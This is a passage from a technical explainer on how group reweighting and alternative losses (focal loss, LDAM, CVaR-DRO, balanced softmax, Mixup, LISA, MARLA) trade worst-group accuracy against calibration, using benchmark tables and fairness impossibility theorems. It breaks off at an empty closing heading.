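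A team with very few minority cases could first subtract the shift that the formula gives for each attribute value, which requires no minority cases, and then fit a single Platt map, which has two parameters, to the whole calibration set. The minority's probabilities will still be wrong if the network's actual shift matches the formula more closely in one group than in another, and a handful of minority cases would be too few to detect the difference.

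## How do the training loss and the strength of the weights change the result?

So far, upweighting has mostly meant giving every group the same total weight. Weaker weights shift the predicted probabilities less, so the probabilities need less correction afterwards, but they usually raise worst-group accuracy less too. Other training losses emphasise difficult examples or rare labels, and several distort probabilities without raising worst-group accuracy.

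### Square-root weights

A common compromise is to weight each group by one divided by the square root of its share of the training data. This halves the log-odds shift from full inverse weighting. In CelebA, the predicted odds of blond hair rise by a factor of 6.9 instead of 48.2 for men, and 1.8 instead of 3.1 for women. A man whose true probability of being blond is 10% then gets a prediction of 44% instead of 84%.

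The table gives WGA and then ECE, both in percent, for these weights in the SubpopBench experiments of Yang and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM | Square-root weights | Full group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 / 3.3 | 82.4 / 5.8 | 89.7 / 7.9 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 / 8.1 | 71.7 / 10.3 | 72.5 / 12.0 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 / 8.6 | 70.0 / 18.8 | 75.7 / 20.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 / 2.1 | 37.2 / 4.2 | 60.5 / 14.1 |
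| CXRMultisite | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 4.1 | 19.4 / 37.2 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 12.9 | 78.6 / 8.2 | 86.9 / 7.0 |

On CelebA, square-root weights gave about three quarters of the gain in WGA with about half of the rise in ECE. They gave 91% of the gain with 56% of the rise on CivilComments, and 44% with 18% on MIMICNotes. It makes sense that the rise in ECE shrank more than the gain in WGA, because when a risk is small, the error grows roughly in proportion to the factor that multiplies the odds, not to its logarithm. Multiplying the odds by 9 turns a 2% risk of death into 16%, while multiplying them by 3 turns it into 6%.

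CheXpert shows no such benefit. On CXRMultisite, square-root weights raised ECE without improving WGA. With these weights, the ideal model predicts pneumonia in the hospital collection where it is rare once its true probability exceeds 4.2%, but only 0.2% of the X-rays there show pneumonia.

A calibrated model with a lower decision threshold could make the same decisions as the ideal square-root model without raising ECE. For men in CelebA, that threshold is 12.6%. Weaker weights are therefore most useful when people can't change the threshold or when the weights also help the network learn.

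There are other ways to weaken the weights. Kimura and Hino describe raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, of which the square root is one case, and *relative weights*, which have the form

target share / [(1 − λ) · training share + λ · target share]

With λ = 0.5, no example can have a weight above 2. If the target is four equal groups in CelebA, the odds of blond hair rise by a factor of only 2.6 for men and 1.8 for women. Both methods are more stable than full weights in small samples, but they no longer match the target population exactly.

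The *class-balanced loss* also limits the weights. It divides each example's loss by the "effective number" of examples in its group, (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where n is the group's size. With β = 0.9999, this number levels off at 10,000, so groups much larger than that all get about the same weight. In SubpopBench, the class-balanced loss reached a WGA of 89.4% and an ECE of 8.4 on CelebA, almost the same as with full weights. Yang and colleagues chose β for high WGA, which probably favoured values that barely limit the weights.

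### Why full weights can be too strong

Full weights have a drawback even for someone who cares only about a balanced population, because they make a model depend heavily on a few examples. A standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, this size is about 650 with full group weights and about 3,200 with square-root weights.

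Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, calculate the best weights for a simple case. They fit a linear regression to two groups that need different intercepts but the same slopes, while the model has only one intercept. If the minority's share is p_tr in training and p_te in the target population, its best share of the total weight is approximately

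p* = (p_te + η · p_tr) / (1 + η)

with η = σ²(d + 1) / [n · Δ² · p_tr · (1 − p_tr)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features, n the number of training examples, and Δ the difference between the two intercepts. The weights should be closer to the training mix when the data are scarce or noisy, there are many features, or the groups are similar. Asiaee and Aryan reached the same qualitative conclusion for a broader class of models.

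Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, there are 50 features, and σ² and Δ both equal 1.

| Training examples | Best share of the weight for the minority | Weight of a minority example relative to a majority one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29% | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 46% | 7.6 |
| 50,000 | 49.6% | 8.8 |

Full weighting would count each minority example 9 times, giving the minority half of the total weight. With 500 examples, the best weight is closer to 3, the square root of 9.

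For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues search for the group weights by fitting the last layer with initial group weights, measuring its loss on held-out data weighted to the target mix, adjusting the group weights to reduce that loss, and repeating. They tested this with five methods, including group weights, DFR and Group DRO, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, the optimised weights significantly improved the target accuracy (at the 10% level), by up to 5.61%. The target was average accuracy over equally weighted groups for three of the methods and worst-group accuracy for the other two.

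The gains were largest on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset. On CelebA, the gains peaked when Holstege and colleagues kept about a tenth of the data and were smaller when they kept 5%, probably because the search overfitted the small held-out set.

These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. Weaker weights should bring the predicted probabilities closer to those for the training mix. But the search uses a held-out loss for the target mix, so with enough data it should arrive at the full log-odds shift instead.

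### Focal loss

*Focal loss* gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. If q is the probability that the model assigns to the true label, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ · log q

where γ is a positive number chosen before training. Log loss is the case γ = 0. With γ = 2, an example whose true label gets a probability of 90% has only a hundredth of its log loss, while one at 10% keeps 81% of it.

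Focal loss isn't proper, so even an ideal model trained with it doesn't output true probabilities. To see why, write φ(q) for the focal loss. With two labels and a true probability p for label 1, the average loss is p · φ(q) + (1 − p) · φ(1 − q). Setting its derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = φ′(1 − q) / φ′(q)

where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Solving this for q shows what the ideal model outputs.

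| True probability | Output with γ = 1 | Output with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 54% |
| 90% | 77% | 69% |
| 99% | 93% | 85% |

Focal loss therefore makes the ideal model underconfident. The same equation converts the model's output back into a true probability. With γ = 1, for example, an output of 80% corresponds to a true probability of 92%. With more than two labels, each label's true probability is proportional to 1 / |φ′(q)|, where q is the model's output for that label.

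The table also shows why focal loss does little for rare groups. The ideal model under focal loss outputs more than 50% only when the true probability is above 50%, so it makes the same decisions as under ERM. The "hard" examples that focal loss emphasises include blond men, but also ambiguous people who turn out not to be blond.

The next table gives the SubpopBench results for focal loss, LDAM, CVaR-DRO and balanced softmax, again with WGA first and ECE second. Explanations of the last three losses follow.

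| Dataset | ERM | Focal loss | LDAM | CVaR-DRO | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 / 3.3 | 59.1 / 3.2 | 59.6 / 28.3 | 64.1 / 2.6 | 83.3 / 8.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 / 2.1 | 19.1 / 8.1 | 5.3 / 28.9 | 23.0 / 4.2 | 73.1 / 23.5 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 / 8.6 | 42.1 / 16.1 | 36.4 / 32.3 | 57.9 / 40.4 | 75.4 / 23.9 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 / 8.1 | 62.0 / 6.7 | 37.4 / 21.1 | 68.7 / 32.9 | 71.2 / 10.3 |
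| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 12.9 | 71.6 / 6.9 | 71.0 / 13.7 | 75.5 / 8.2 | 74.1 / 9.8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 / 8.1 | 69.4 / 4.4 | 69.6 / 33.4 | 63.0 / 41.4 | 66.9 / 8.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 / 3.4 | 68.7 / 10.1 | 68.6 / 22.0 | 68.6 / 7.8 | 68.4 / 5.0 |

Focal loss changed worst-group accuracy (WGA) by less than 4 points on every dataset in the table except CheXpert, where WGA fell by 8 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all eight non-medical datasets in the benchmark, though only from 3.3 to 3.2 on CelebA, and rose on all four medical ones. Focal loss lowers confidence, which improves calibration in a network that would otherwise be overconfident but worsens it in one that is already well calibrated.

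Focal loss most clearly harmed calibration on CXRMultisite, where ECE rose from 0.3 to 11.5 while WGA stayed at zero. About 1.7% of the patients have pneumonia, and the equation turns a probability of 1.7% into 9.5% with γ = 1 and 18% with γ = 2. So the network greatly overestimated the risk but still predicted pneumonia for almost no patients.

Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, by an amount fitted on held-out data. If focal loss happened to calibrate a network, applying the recovery equation would make it overconfident again.

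### LDAM

The *label-distribution-aware margin* (LDAM) loss requires the true label's logit to exceed the others by a larger margin when that label is rare. During training, it subtracts a margin from the true label's logit before calculating log loss. The margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples with that label. In CelebA, the margin for blond hair is about 1.5 times the margin for other hair.

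Unequal margins are meant for networks that can fit all their training data. Weights have little effect on where such a network's boundary eventually ends up, but unequal margins can still move it away from the rare label.

For ambiguous examples, however, LDAM hardly favours the rare label. Let m₁ and m₀ be the margins for labels 1 and 0, and let σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The ideal model then predicts label 1 when its true probability exceeds

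σ(m₀) / [σ(m₀) + σ(m₁)]

For blond hair, this threshold is between 47% and 50% in all the settings that Yang and colleagues searched. Full group weights lower it to 2.0% for men. LDAM's slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ERM's on CelebA is therefore unsurprising.

The margins probably don't account for most of LDAM's very high ECE. On NICO++, its ECE was 68.7 with 83% accuracy. Average confidence can exceed that accuracy by at most 17 points, so the network must have been extremely underconfident. LDAM also multiplies the logits by 10 or 30 during training, and leaving out this factor at prediction would cause such underconfidence. If that happened, a single temperature would remove most of the calibration error.

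Living17 fits this explanation. The networks are right only about a quarter of the time on this dataset, so low confidence is appropriate, and LDAM's ECE was 9.7 compared with 53.5 for ERM.

### CVaR-DRO

CVaR-DRO trains without groups by minimising the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. Minority examples with high losses get a lot of weight, but so do ambiguous and mislabelled examples from every group.

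Suppose 10 out of 100 similar X-rays show a disease, and α is 0.2, so CVaR-DRO averages only the 20 highest losses. A model that gives every X-ray a 10% probability of disease has a loss of 2.30 on each of the 10 diseased X-rays and 0.11 on each of the others, so the 20 highest losses average 1.20. If it gives every X-ray 50% instead, every loss is 0.69, and the average falls to 0.69. The best prediction under CVaR-DRO is 50%, which is five times the true probability.

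Clearer X-rays don't restore the model's confidence. Once the highest losses are near 0.69, raising a correct prediction from 51% to 99% doesn't lower the training loss, because that example's loss no longer counts toward it. Group DRO has a similar weakness when one group is much harder to predict than another.

Three results in SubpopBench seem to come from models that gave every label nearly the same probability. On MultiNLI, which has three labels, CVaR-DRO had an accuracy of 75.1% and an ECE of 41.4. Its average confidence must have been about 34%, barely above the one third it would have if it treated all labels as equally likely. On CheXpert, the "no disease" label has a share of about 10%, so giving everyone a 50% chance of it would produce an ECE of about 40. The reported ECE is 40.4. On CivilComments, the same calculation gives 32, and the reported ECE is 32.9.

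Lower confidence did not consistently help the worst group. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell on MultiNLI but rose by 8 points on CheXpert and 5 on CivilComments. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested CVaR-DRO on records of intensive-care patients without using any groups. CVaR-DRO had a WGA of 38.3%, compared with 72.1% for both ERM and focal loss. On a registry of patients with acute heart disease, CVaR-DRO reached 88.7%, compared with 91.3% for focal loss and 93.3% for ERM.

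### Putting the label frequencies into the loss

*Balanced softmax* corrects for rare labels inside the loss. If z_k is the network's logit for label k and π_k is that label's share of the training data, the probabilities used during training are

q_k = π_k · exp(z_k) / Σⱼ πⱼ · exp(zⱼ)

Training with log loss fits q to the true probabilities in the training population. Because q already includes the label frequencies, the logits z alone give the probabilities for a population in which every label is equally common.

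The same network can therefore serve several populations. Blond people make up 14.9% of the CelebA training set. Suppose a photo's true probability of showing blond hair is 10% in that population. The logits alone give 39%, as class weights would. Multiplying by the training shares brings this back to 10%, and multiplying instead by the shares in a new collection where 30% of people are blond gives 21%.

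*Logit adjustment* generalises this by adding τ · log π_k to each logit during training. With τ = 1 it is balanced softmax, and with τ = 0.5 it has the same ideal solution as square-root weights. One can also train with ordinary log loss and subtract τ · log π_k from the logits at prediction. For two labels, this is another way to lower the threshold for predicting the rare one.

In SubpopBench, balanced softmax behaved as if its predictions used the logits alone, without the label shares. Its ECE on MIMICNotes was 23.5, although its AUROC of 85.4% was no worse than ERM's. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by the label shares would probably remove most of this calibration error. A system could keep the gain in WGA by using the logits alone for its decisions and reporting probabilities that include the label shares.

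Balanced softmax should also give about the same results as class weights, and on CelebA it did. When Yang and colleagues trained models without sex labels, class weights gave a WGA of 81.5% and an ECE of 7.8, and balanced softmax gave 83.3% and 8.4.

Correcting for the label alone doesn't remove the link between label and attribute. On CXRMultisite, balanced softmax had 90% accuracy averaged over the two labels, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.5%. It still relied on which hospital collection an X-ray came from. Replacing π_k with the label's share within each attribute value would give the same ideal solution as full group weights, as long as the attribute can be determined from the input.

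### Mixing training examples

*Mixup* trains a model on blends of two randomly chosen examples. A blend might be 70% of one photo and 30% of another, with its label split in the same proportions. The split labels discourage extreme probabilities, but the random pairing doesn't favour any group.

*LISA* chooses the pairs by their labels and attributes. Some pairs have the same label but different attributes, such as a blond man and a blond woman, so mixing them blurs the attribute and keeps the label. Others have the same attribute but different labels, such as a blond man and a man with dark hair, so the attribute doesn't help predict the label. When the attributes are unknown, LISA's results in SubpopBench are identical to Mixup's.

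| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 / 3.3 | 57.8 / 2.5 | 86.5 / 7.7 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 / 2.1 | 22.7 / 2.0 | 58.0 / 15.5 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 / 8.6 | 37.4 / 16.1 | 75.6 / 21.5 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 12.9 | 78.2 / 7.0 | 88.7 / 5.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 / 8.1 | 68.5 / 9.4 | 73.3 / 4.3 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 / 6.3 | 81.0 / 2.3 | 84.1 / 25.4 |

Mixup lowered ECE on all six datasets of ordinary photographs, including NICO++, where ECE fell from 10.4 to 2.5. It raised WGA by 9 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by 5 on CelebA. The results on CheXpert varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points for ECE.

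On CelebA, MIMICNotes and CheXpert, LISA's WGA and ECE were close to those of full group weights. LISA should cause much of the same log-odds shift as the weights, because whenever it blends two men with different hair colours, one of them is blond. The target for these pairs is therefore half "blond" on average, even though only 2% of the men in the dataset are blond.

On MultiNLI, where the labels are already nearly balanced, LISA improved both WGA and ECE. On MetaShift, its ECE was 25.4, but the network was wrong only 10.5% of the time. Overconfidence alone can't explain that gap, so the network must have been mostly underconfident. If most of the blended training images were close to half and half, the network would have seen few clear images that deserved a confident answer.

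### Evidential alignment and MARLA

Some newer methods use a model's own uncertainty to find the examples that need more weight. *Evidential alignment*, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, propose, does this without group labels. It first trains the last layer to output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K labels. The probability of label k and the overall uncertainty are

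(e_k + 1) / S and K / S, where S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

With two labels, and evidence of 8 for one and 0 for the other, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence for either label, both get 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

The second step, "evidential calibration", retrains the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples for each label. Despite its name, it doesn't match predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. Correctly classified examples get a weight of 1, and misclassified ones get a weight equal to their uncertainty. Because the uncertainty can't exceed 1, the published formula never gives a misclassified example more weight than a correctly classified one, although Ye and colleagues describe the step as upweighting misclassified examples.

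The first step should also make the model underconfident. Its loss includes a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero and reaches full strength after several passes through the data. At full strength, an image whose label is certain has the lowest loss when the evidence for that label is 0.62, which gives the label a probability of only 62%. The second step uses ordinary log loss, which could correct this, but another penalty keeps the parameters close to those from the first step. Ye and colleagues report accuracy but no calibration error.

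The reported gains in worst-group accuracy were large, but Gourabathina and colleagues got much lower figures on every dataset except CheXpert when they ran the method themselves without group labels.

| Dataset | WGA, Ye and colleagues | WGA, Gourabathina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2% | 78.9% |
| CelebA | 84.4% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| CivilComments | 80.2% | 48.4% |
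| CheXpert | 73.6% | 74.5% |

The choice of held-out data may explain part of the difference on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set, in which each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Drawing equal numbers of each type therefore also balances the four groups, even though the method uses no group labels. With only a tenth of the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell to 83.0%.

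Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp[γ(1 − q)], where q is the probability that an ordinary network assigned to the true label. It then finds a few directions in the network's features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the logits only along those directions. Without any group labels, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA.

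These weights also distort probabilities. For similar inputs with a true probability p, they would shift the ideal log-odds by γ(1 − 2p). With γ = 2, this turns 10% into 35% and 90% into 65%. The restriction to a few directions may prevent much of this shift, but Gourabathina and colleagues judge MARLA mainly by accuracy. To test how MARLA depends on the original network's calibration, they used temperature scaling to make that network more or less confident, and found only limited harm.

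## Must accuracy for the worst group conflict with calibration?

Adjusting an ordinary model's decision threshold can often raise worst-group accuracy about as much as upweighting does, without changing the model's probabilities. This suggests that worst-group accuracy and calibration are compatible. However, some well-known fairness theorems seem to conflict with this. They show that if an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated model almost always has different error rates in the two groups.

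### Calibration and equal error rates

The theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The program's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both races, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race.

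Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without the outcome do too.

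The proof is short. Let μ be the share of a group that has the outcome, x the average score of members without it, and y the average score of members with it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score is μ, so

(1 − μ) · x + μ · y = μ

Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another are ill. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y the average score of ill patients, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal the fraction who are ill, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score identifies every ill patient with certainty. This holds for any method of computing the score. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal frequencies in the two groups.

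Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a share p of N defendants will reoffend. Let FNR be the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, FPR the share of other defendants whom it wrongly flags as high-risk, and PPV the share of flagged defendants who do reoffend (the program's precision). The program correctly flags N · p · (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N · (1 − p) · FPR. By the definition of PPV, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging gives

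FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different reoffense rates (p), their FPRs must differ, unless every flag is correct or the program misses every reoffender. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%, the FPR would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

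Even a calibrated score can have different PPVs in two groups at the same threshold, because the flagged members of one group may have higher scores than those of the other.

### Equalising one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, ask how much equality is possible if the score has to stay calibrated. They measure errors by average scores, so that x is the error for healthy patients and 1 − y the error for ill ones. Rearranging the equation for calibrated scores gives

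μ · (1 − y) = (1 − μ) · x

Within a group, each error therefore determines the other. If the outcome is more common in one group, a calibrated score can equalise x, 1 − y or one weighted sum of them across groups. Equalising any two of these would again require perfect prediction.

Equalising even one type of error between groups can make predictions much worse for one of them. Suppose 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are ill, and that ill patients have an average score of 0.4 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. If nobody can improve the predictions for group 1, the scores for group 2 have to get worse to match. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of group 2 with the group's average risk of 30%. Two thirds of the group would lose their individual predictions. Ill patients would then average 0.4 in both groups, but the average score of healthy patients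 in group 2 would rise from 0.17 to 0.26, compared with 0.15 in group 1. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can equalise the errors while making the predictions less inaccurate than this.

They tried this on three datasets. On Adult, which uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, equalising the errors for high earners between men and women widened the gap in errors for everyone else. On a heart disease dataset, the two age groups had nearly equal combined error rates to begin with, so little had to change. On COMPAS, the method could not equalise the false positive rates, because the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving every white defendant the same average risk.

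### A higher minimum does not require equality

High worst-group accuracy (WGA) doesn't require equal error rates across groups. When groups combine label and attribute, as in CelebA, the four group accuracies are one minus the false positive rate and one minus the false negative rate for each sex. Accuracies of 99%, 95%, 92% and 90% give a WGA of 90%. The method of Pleiss and colleagues produces equality by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which doesn't improve accuracy for the worst group.

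Scores can even be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that decisions can come from a calibrated score with a cut-off t if and only if, in every group, at least a share t of the people flagged have the outcome and less than a share t of those not flagged do.

To apply this to CelebA, suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of each of the four groups in the test set. The numbers of blond and non-blond people then imply the following.

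| Sex | Share blond among those labelled blond | Share blond among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18% | 0.3% |
| Women | 70% | 2.7% |

A score that takes only these four values is calibrated within each sex. Any single cut-off between 2.7% and 18% reproduces the model's decisions and gives men and women the same error rates. Chouldechova's identity still holds because the PPV differs between the sexes, at 18% for men and 70% for women.

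This score discards a lot of information because it has only two values for each sex. Reich and Vijaykumar give an algorithm that looks for the most accurate calibrated score leading to equal error rates. On COMPAS, it removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. It works only when the inputs are informative enough, and equal error rates usually require some decisions that differ from the most accurate ones.

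Some definitions of fairness don't conflict with calibration. Brahmbhatt and colleagues call a model fair if it predicts each label in each group as often as the label occurs there, and they show that every model calibrated within groups meets this definition. But they treat a 2% probability of "blond" as a prediction of "blond" 2% of the time. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that gave every man a 2% probability would never label a man blond, so it could be fair in this sense and still have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

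### Forcing groups to look alike

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much calibration can suffer when training aims for equal error rates. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models whose internal representations were similar across groups. The class-conditional version aimed to give people with the same label the same distribution of representations, regardless of group. Because the predictions depend only on the representation, perfect alignment would give both groups the same error rates.

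The experiments used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with half of the positive examples removed from the group that had fewer, to make the groups differ more. The table compares ERM with class-conditional alignment. The equalised-odds gap measures how far error rates differ between groups, and the calibration gap is the difference between the groups' calibration intercepts.

| Dataset or task | Equalised-odds gap, ERM | Equalised-odds gap, aligned | Calibration gap, ERM | Calibration gap, aligned |
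|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.80 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.10 | 2.34 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

On Adult, a calibration gap of 1.80 means that two people from different groups with the same predicted probability have true odds of a high income that differ by a factor of about 6, compared with 1.4 under ERM. AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.86, so the aligned model still ranked people well. Aligning the groups without regard to the label did more damage, lowering AUROC to 0.79 and making both gaps larger than under ERM.

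These results are about alignment, which is meant to equalize error rates, so the theorems predict that calibration will suffer. The theorems don't address upweighting, which is meant to reduce errors where they do the most harm. Parikh and colleagues report differences between groups, and a difference can shrink because the better group gets worse.

In another test, closer to upweighting, the researchers trained aligned models on data in which the label was equally common in both groups, then tested them on data in which its frequency differed increasingly between the groups. The equalised-odds gap stayed small, but the groups' calibration increasingly diverged. Balanced training data cause the same problem for upweighted models.

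### Accurate probabilities are calibrated for every group

The case for compatibility starts with ordinary training. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a model with nearly the lowest possible loss is also nearly calibrated within groups. For squared loss, their bound is

calibration error in a group ≤ 2 · √(excess loss / the group's share of the population)

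The excess loss is the model's average loss minus that of the best predictor that uses both the input and the attribute. Under squared loss, this equals the average squared distance between the two predictors' probabilities. Within a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the average squared distance can be at most ten times as large, so the bound depends on the group's share. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population, 0.06 for a tenth and 0.20 for a hundredth.

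The theorem also covers log loss, with a different constant, and applies to any kind of model. But it uses the unweighted loss. A model trained with label-dependent weights can reach the lowest possible weighted loss and still have a large excess loss in the original population, so the bound doesn't ensure that the model is well calibrated.

Liu and colleagues tested ERM with logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people. The scores were close to calibrated by sex and by race, and only slightly less so when the model did not receive that attribute. They were also close to calibrated for combinations of race and sex. With more training data and more features, outcomes at a given score became more similar across groups, as the theory predicts. These results agree with those of Hansen and colleagues for small neural networks on tabular data.

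ERM did not equalise average scores across groups for people with the same label, however much data it had. Liu and colleagues prove that a model close to the lowest possible loss must have these differences if the outcome is more common in one group and cannot be predicted perfectly. The impossibility theorems therefore apply even to the best predictor, so unequal error rates are not a sign that a model has neglected the minority.

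### One predictor for many groups and losses

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, seek one predictor whose loss in every group is at most slightly higher than that of the best model for that group in a given class. This is a stronger goal than low average loss. Using each group's best model achieves it when the groups don't overlap, but when they do, the best models for two groups may disagree about people who belong to both.

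Rothblum and Yona prove that the goal is achievable when the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and true probability. Squared loss, ordinary classification error and calibration error all meet this condition, but the average of the false positive and false negative rates does not. In a group where a share π is ill, this average is lowest if the model flags everyone whose risk is above π. If a patient with a 30% risk belongs to both a group where 10% are ill and a group where 50% are, flagging the patient lowers the first group's average but raises the second's.

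Worst-group accuracy (WGA) raises the same difficulty when its groups combine label and attribute, because it then depends on these two error rates. Equal group weights on CelebA apply the same rule within each sex. This causes no conflict there, since men and women are separate groups, but it could if the attributes overlapped.

Their algorithm learns probabilities that pass a set of tests. Each test takes a sample from one group and checks whether decisions based on the probabilities do about as well as those of one competing model. If the labels were drawn from those probabilities, the decisions would be the best possible and would pass. The algorithm makes sure the tests give nearly the same results on labels drawn from its probabilities as on real ones, so the decisions must nearly always pass on real labels too.

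The theorem requires a finite number of groups and competing models, and each group must make up some minimum share of the population. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows as the smallest group's share falls. The input must determine who belongs to each group, so "men" can qualify but "blond men" cannot, since hair colour is what the model has to predict. The guarantee is weak if every competing model performs badly on the minority.

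*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to many losses. An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor whose probabilities lead to good decisions for every loss in a large family. For example, one loss might count missed cases four times as heavily as false alarms, and another fifty times as heavily. For each loss, one treats the probabilities as true and picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which requires no retraining or further data. One omnipredictor can therefore replace separate models trained with different weights. In the multi-group version, the loss can also differ between groups, as it does when equal group weighting upweights blond men more than blond women.

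Every multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex losses that do not change too abruptly, relative to a chosen class of models. Finding the predictor efficiently also requires an algorithm that does somewhat better than guessing whenever some model in the class does well. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration is not always enough for non-convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) restates a later theorem that covers non-convex losses too. The theorem requires the predictor to be calibrated overall and *multiaccurate*, which means roughly that its errors average to zero within each of a suitable collection of groups.

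These results extend the earlier point that a threshold on a calibrated model can replace weights to many groups and losses at once.

### Calibration in several environments

Calibration can also help with a model's reliance on a misleading feature, which is the problem upweighting is meant to solve. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a model that assigns a 90% risk of illness to some patients in two hospitals. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the model may be using a feature whose link to the illness differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians make on X-rays.

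The Waterbirds photos in which fog hides the bird show why this works. The background predicts the type of bird in the training set but not in the test set, so no model that uses the background to judge these photos can be calibrated on both sets. A model that ignores the background and gives each one a 23% chance of being a waterbird, which is the share of waterbirds in the training set, is calibrated on the training set and almost calibrated on the test set, where the share is 22%.

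Equal group weights also stop the model from using the background, but they give these photos a probability of 50%. Lowering all the log-odds by 1.2 turns this into 23%, so a single correction makes the group-balanced model nearly calibrated on both sets. The corrected model is less accurate than ERM on the training mix because it doesn't use the background, but it can still be calibrated overall.

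Wald and colleagues prove a general version for simple data. The features follow normal distributions, and some are misleading because their relation to the label changes between environments. The label is equally common in every environment, and a linear classifier combines the features. If there are more than twice as many training environments as misleading features, and the environments differ enough, a classifier calibrated in all of them must give every misleading feature a weight of zero. The wider argument also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the environment doesn't affect the label directly.

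Always predicting the overall frequency would also be calibrated in every environment here, so Wald and colleagues add a penalty for miscalibration to the ordinary training loss rather than training for calibration alone. They also adjust trained models and use calibration to choose between them. They report better performance in new environments on four real datasets and a set of artificially coloured digits.

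Calibration across datasets differs from calibration within each attribute group. A model that gives every foggy photo a 23% chance of showing a waterbird is wrong on each background of the training set, where the true figures are 1.6% and 85%. Calibration across datasets is more useful when the background has nothing to do with the bird. But a patient's sex can affect their risk of a disease, and in that case calibration within each sex usually matters more.

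### When a trade-off remains

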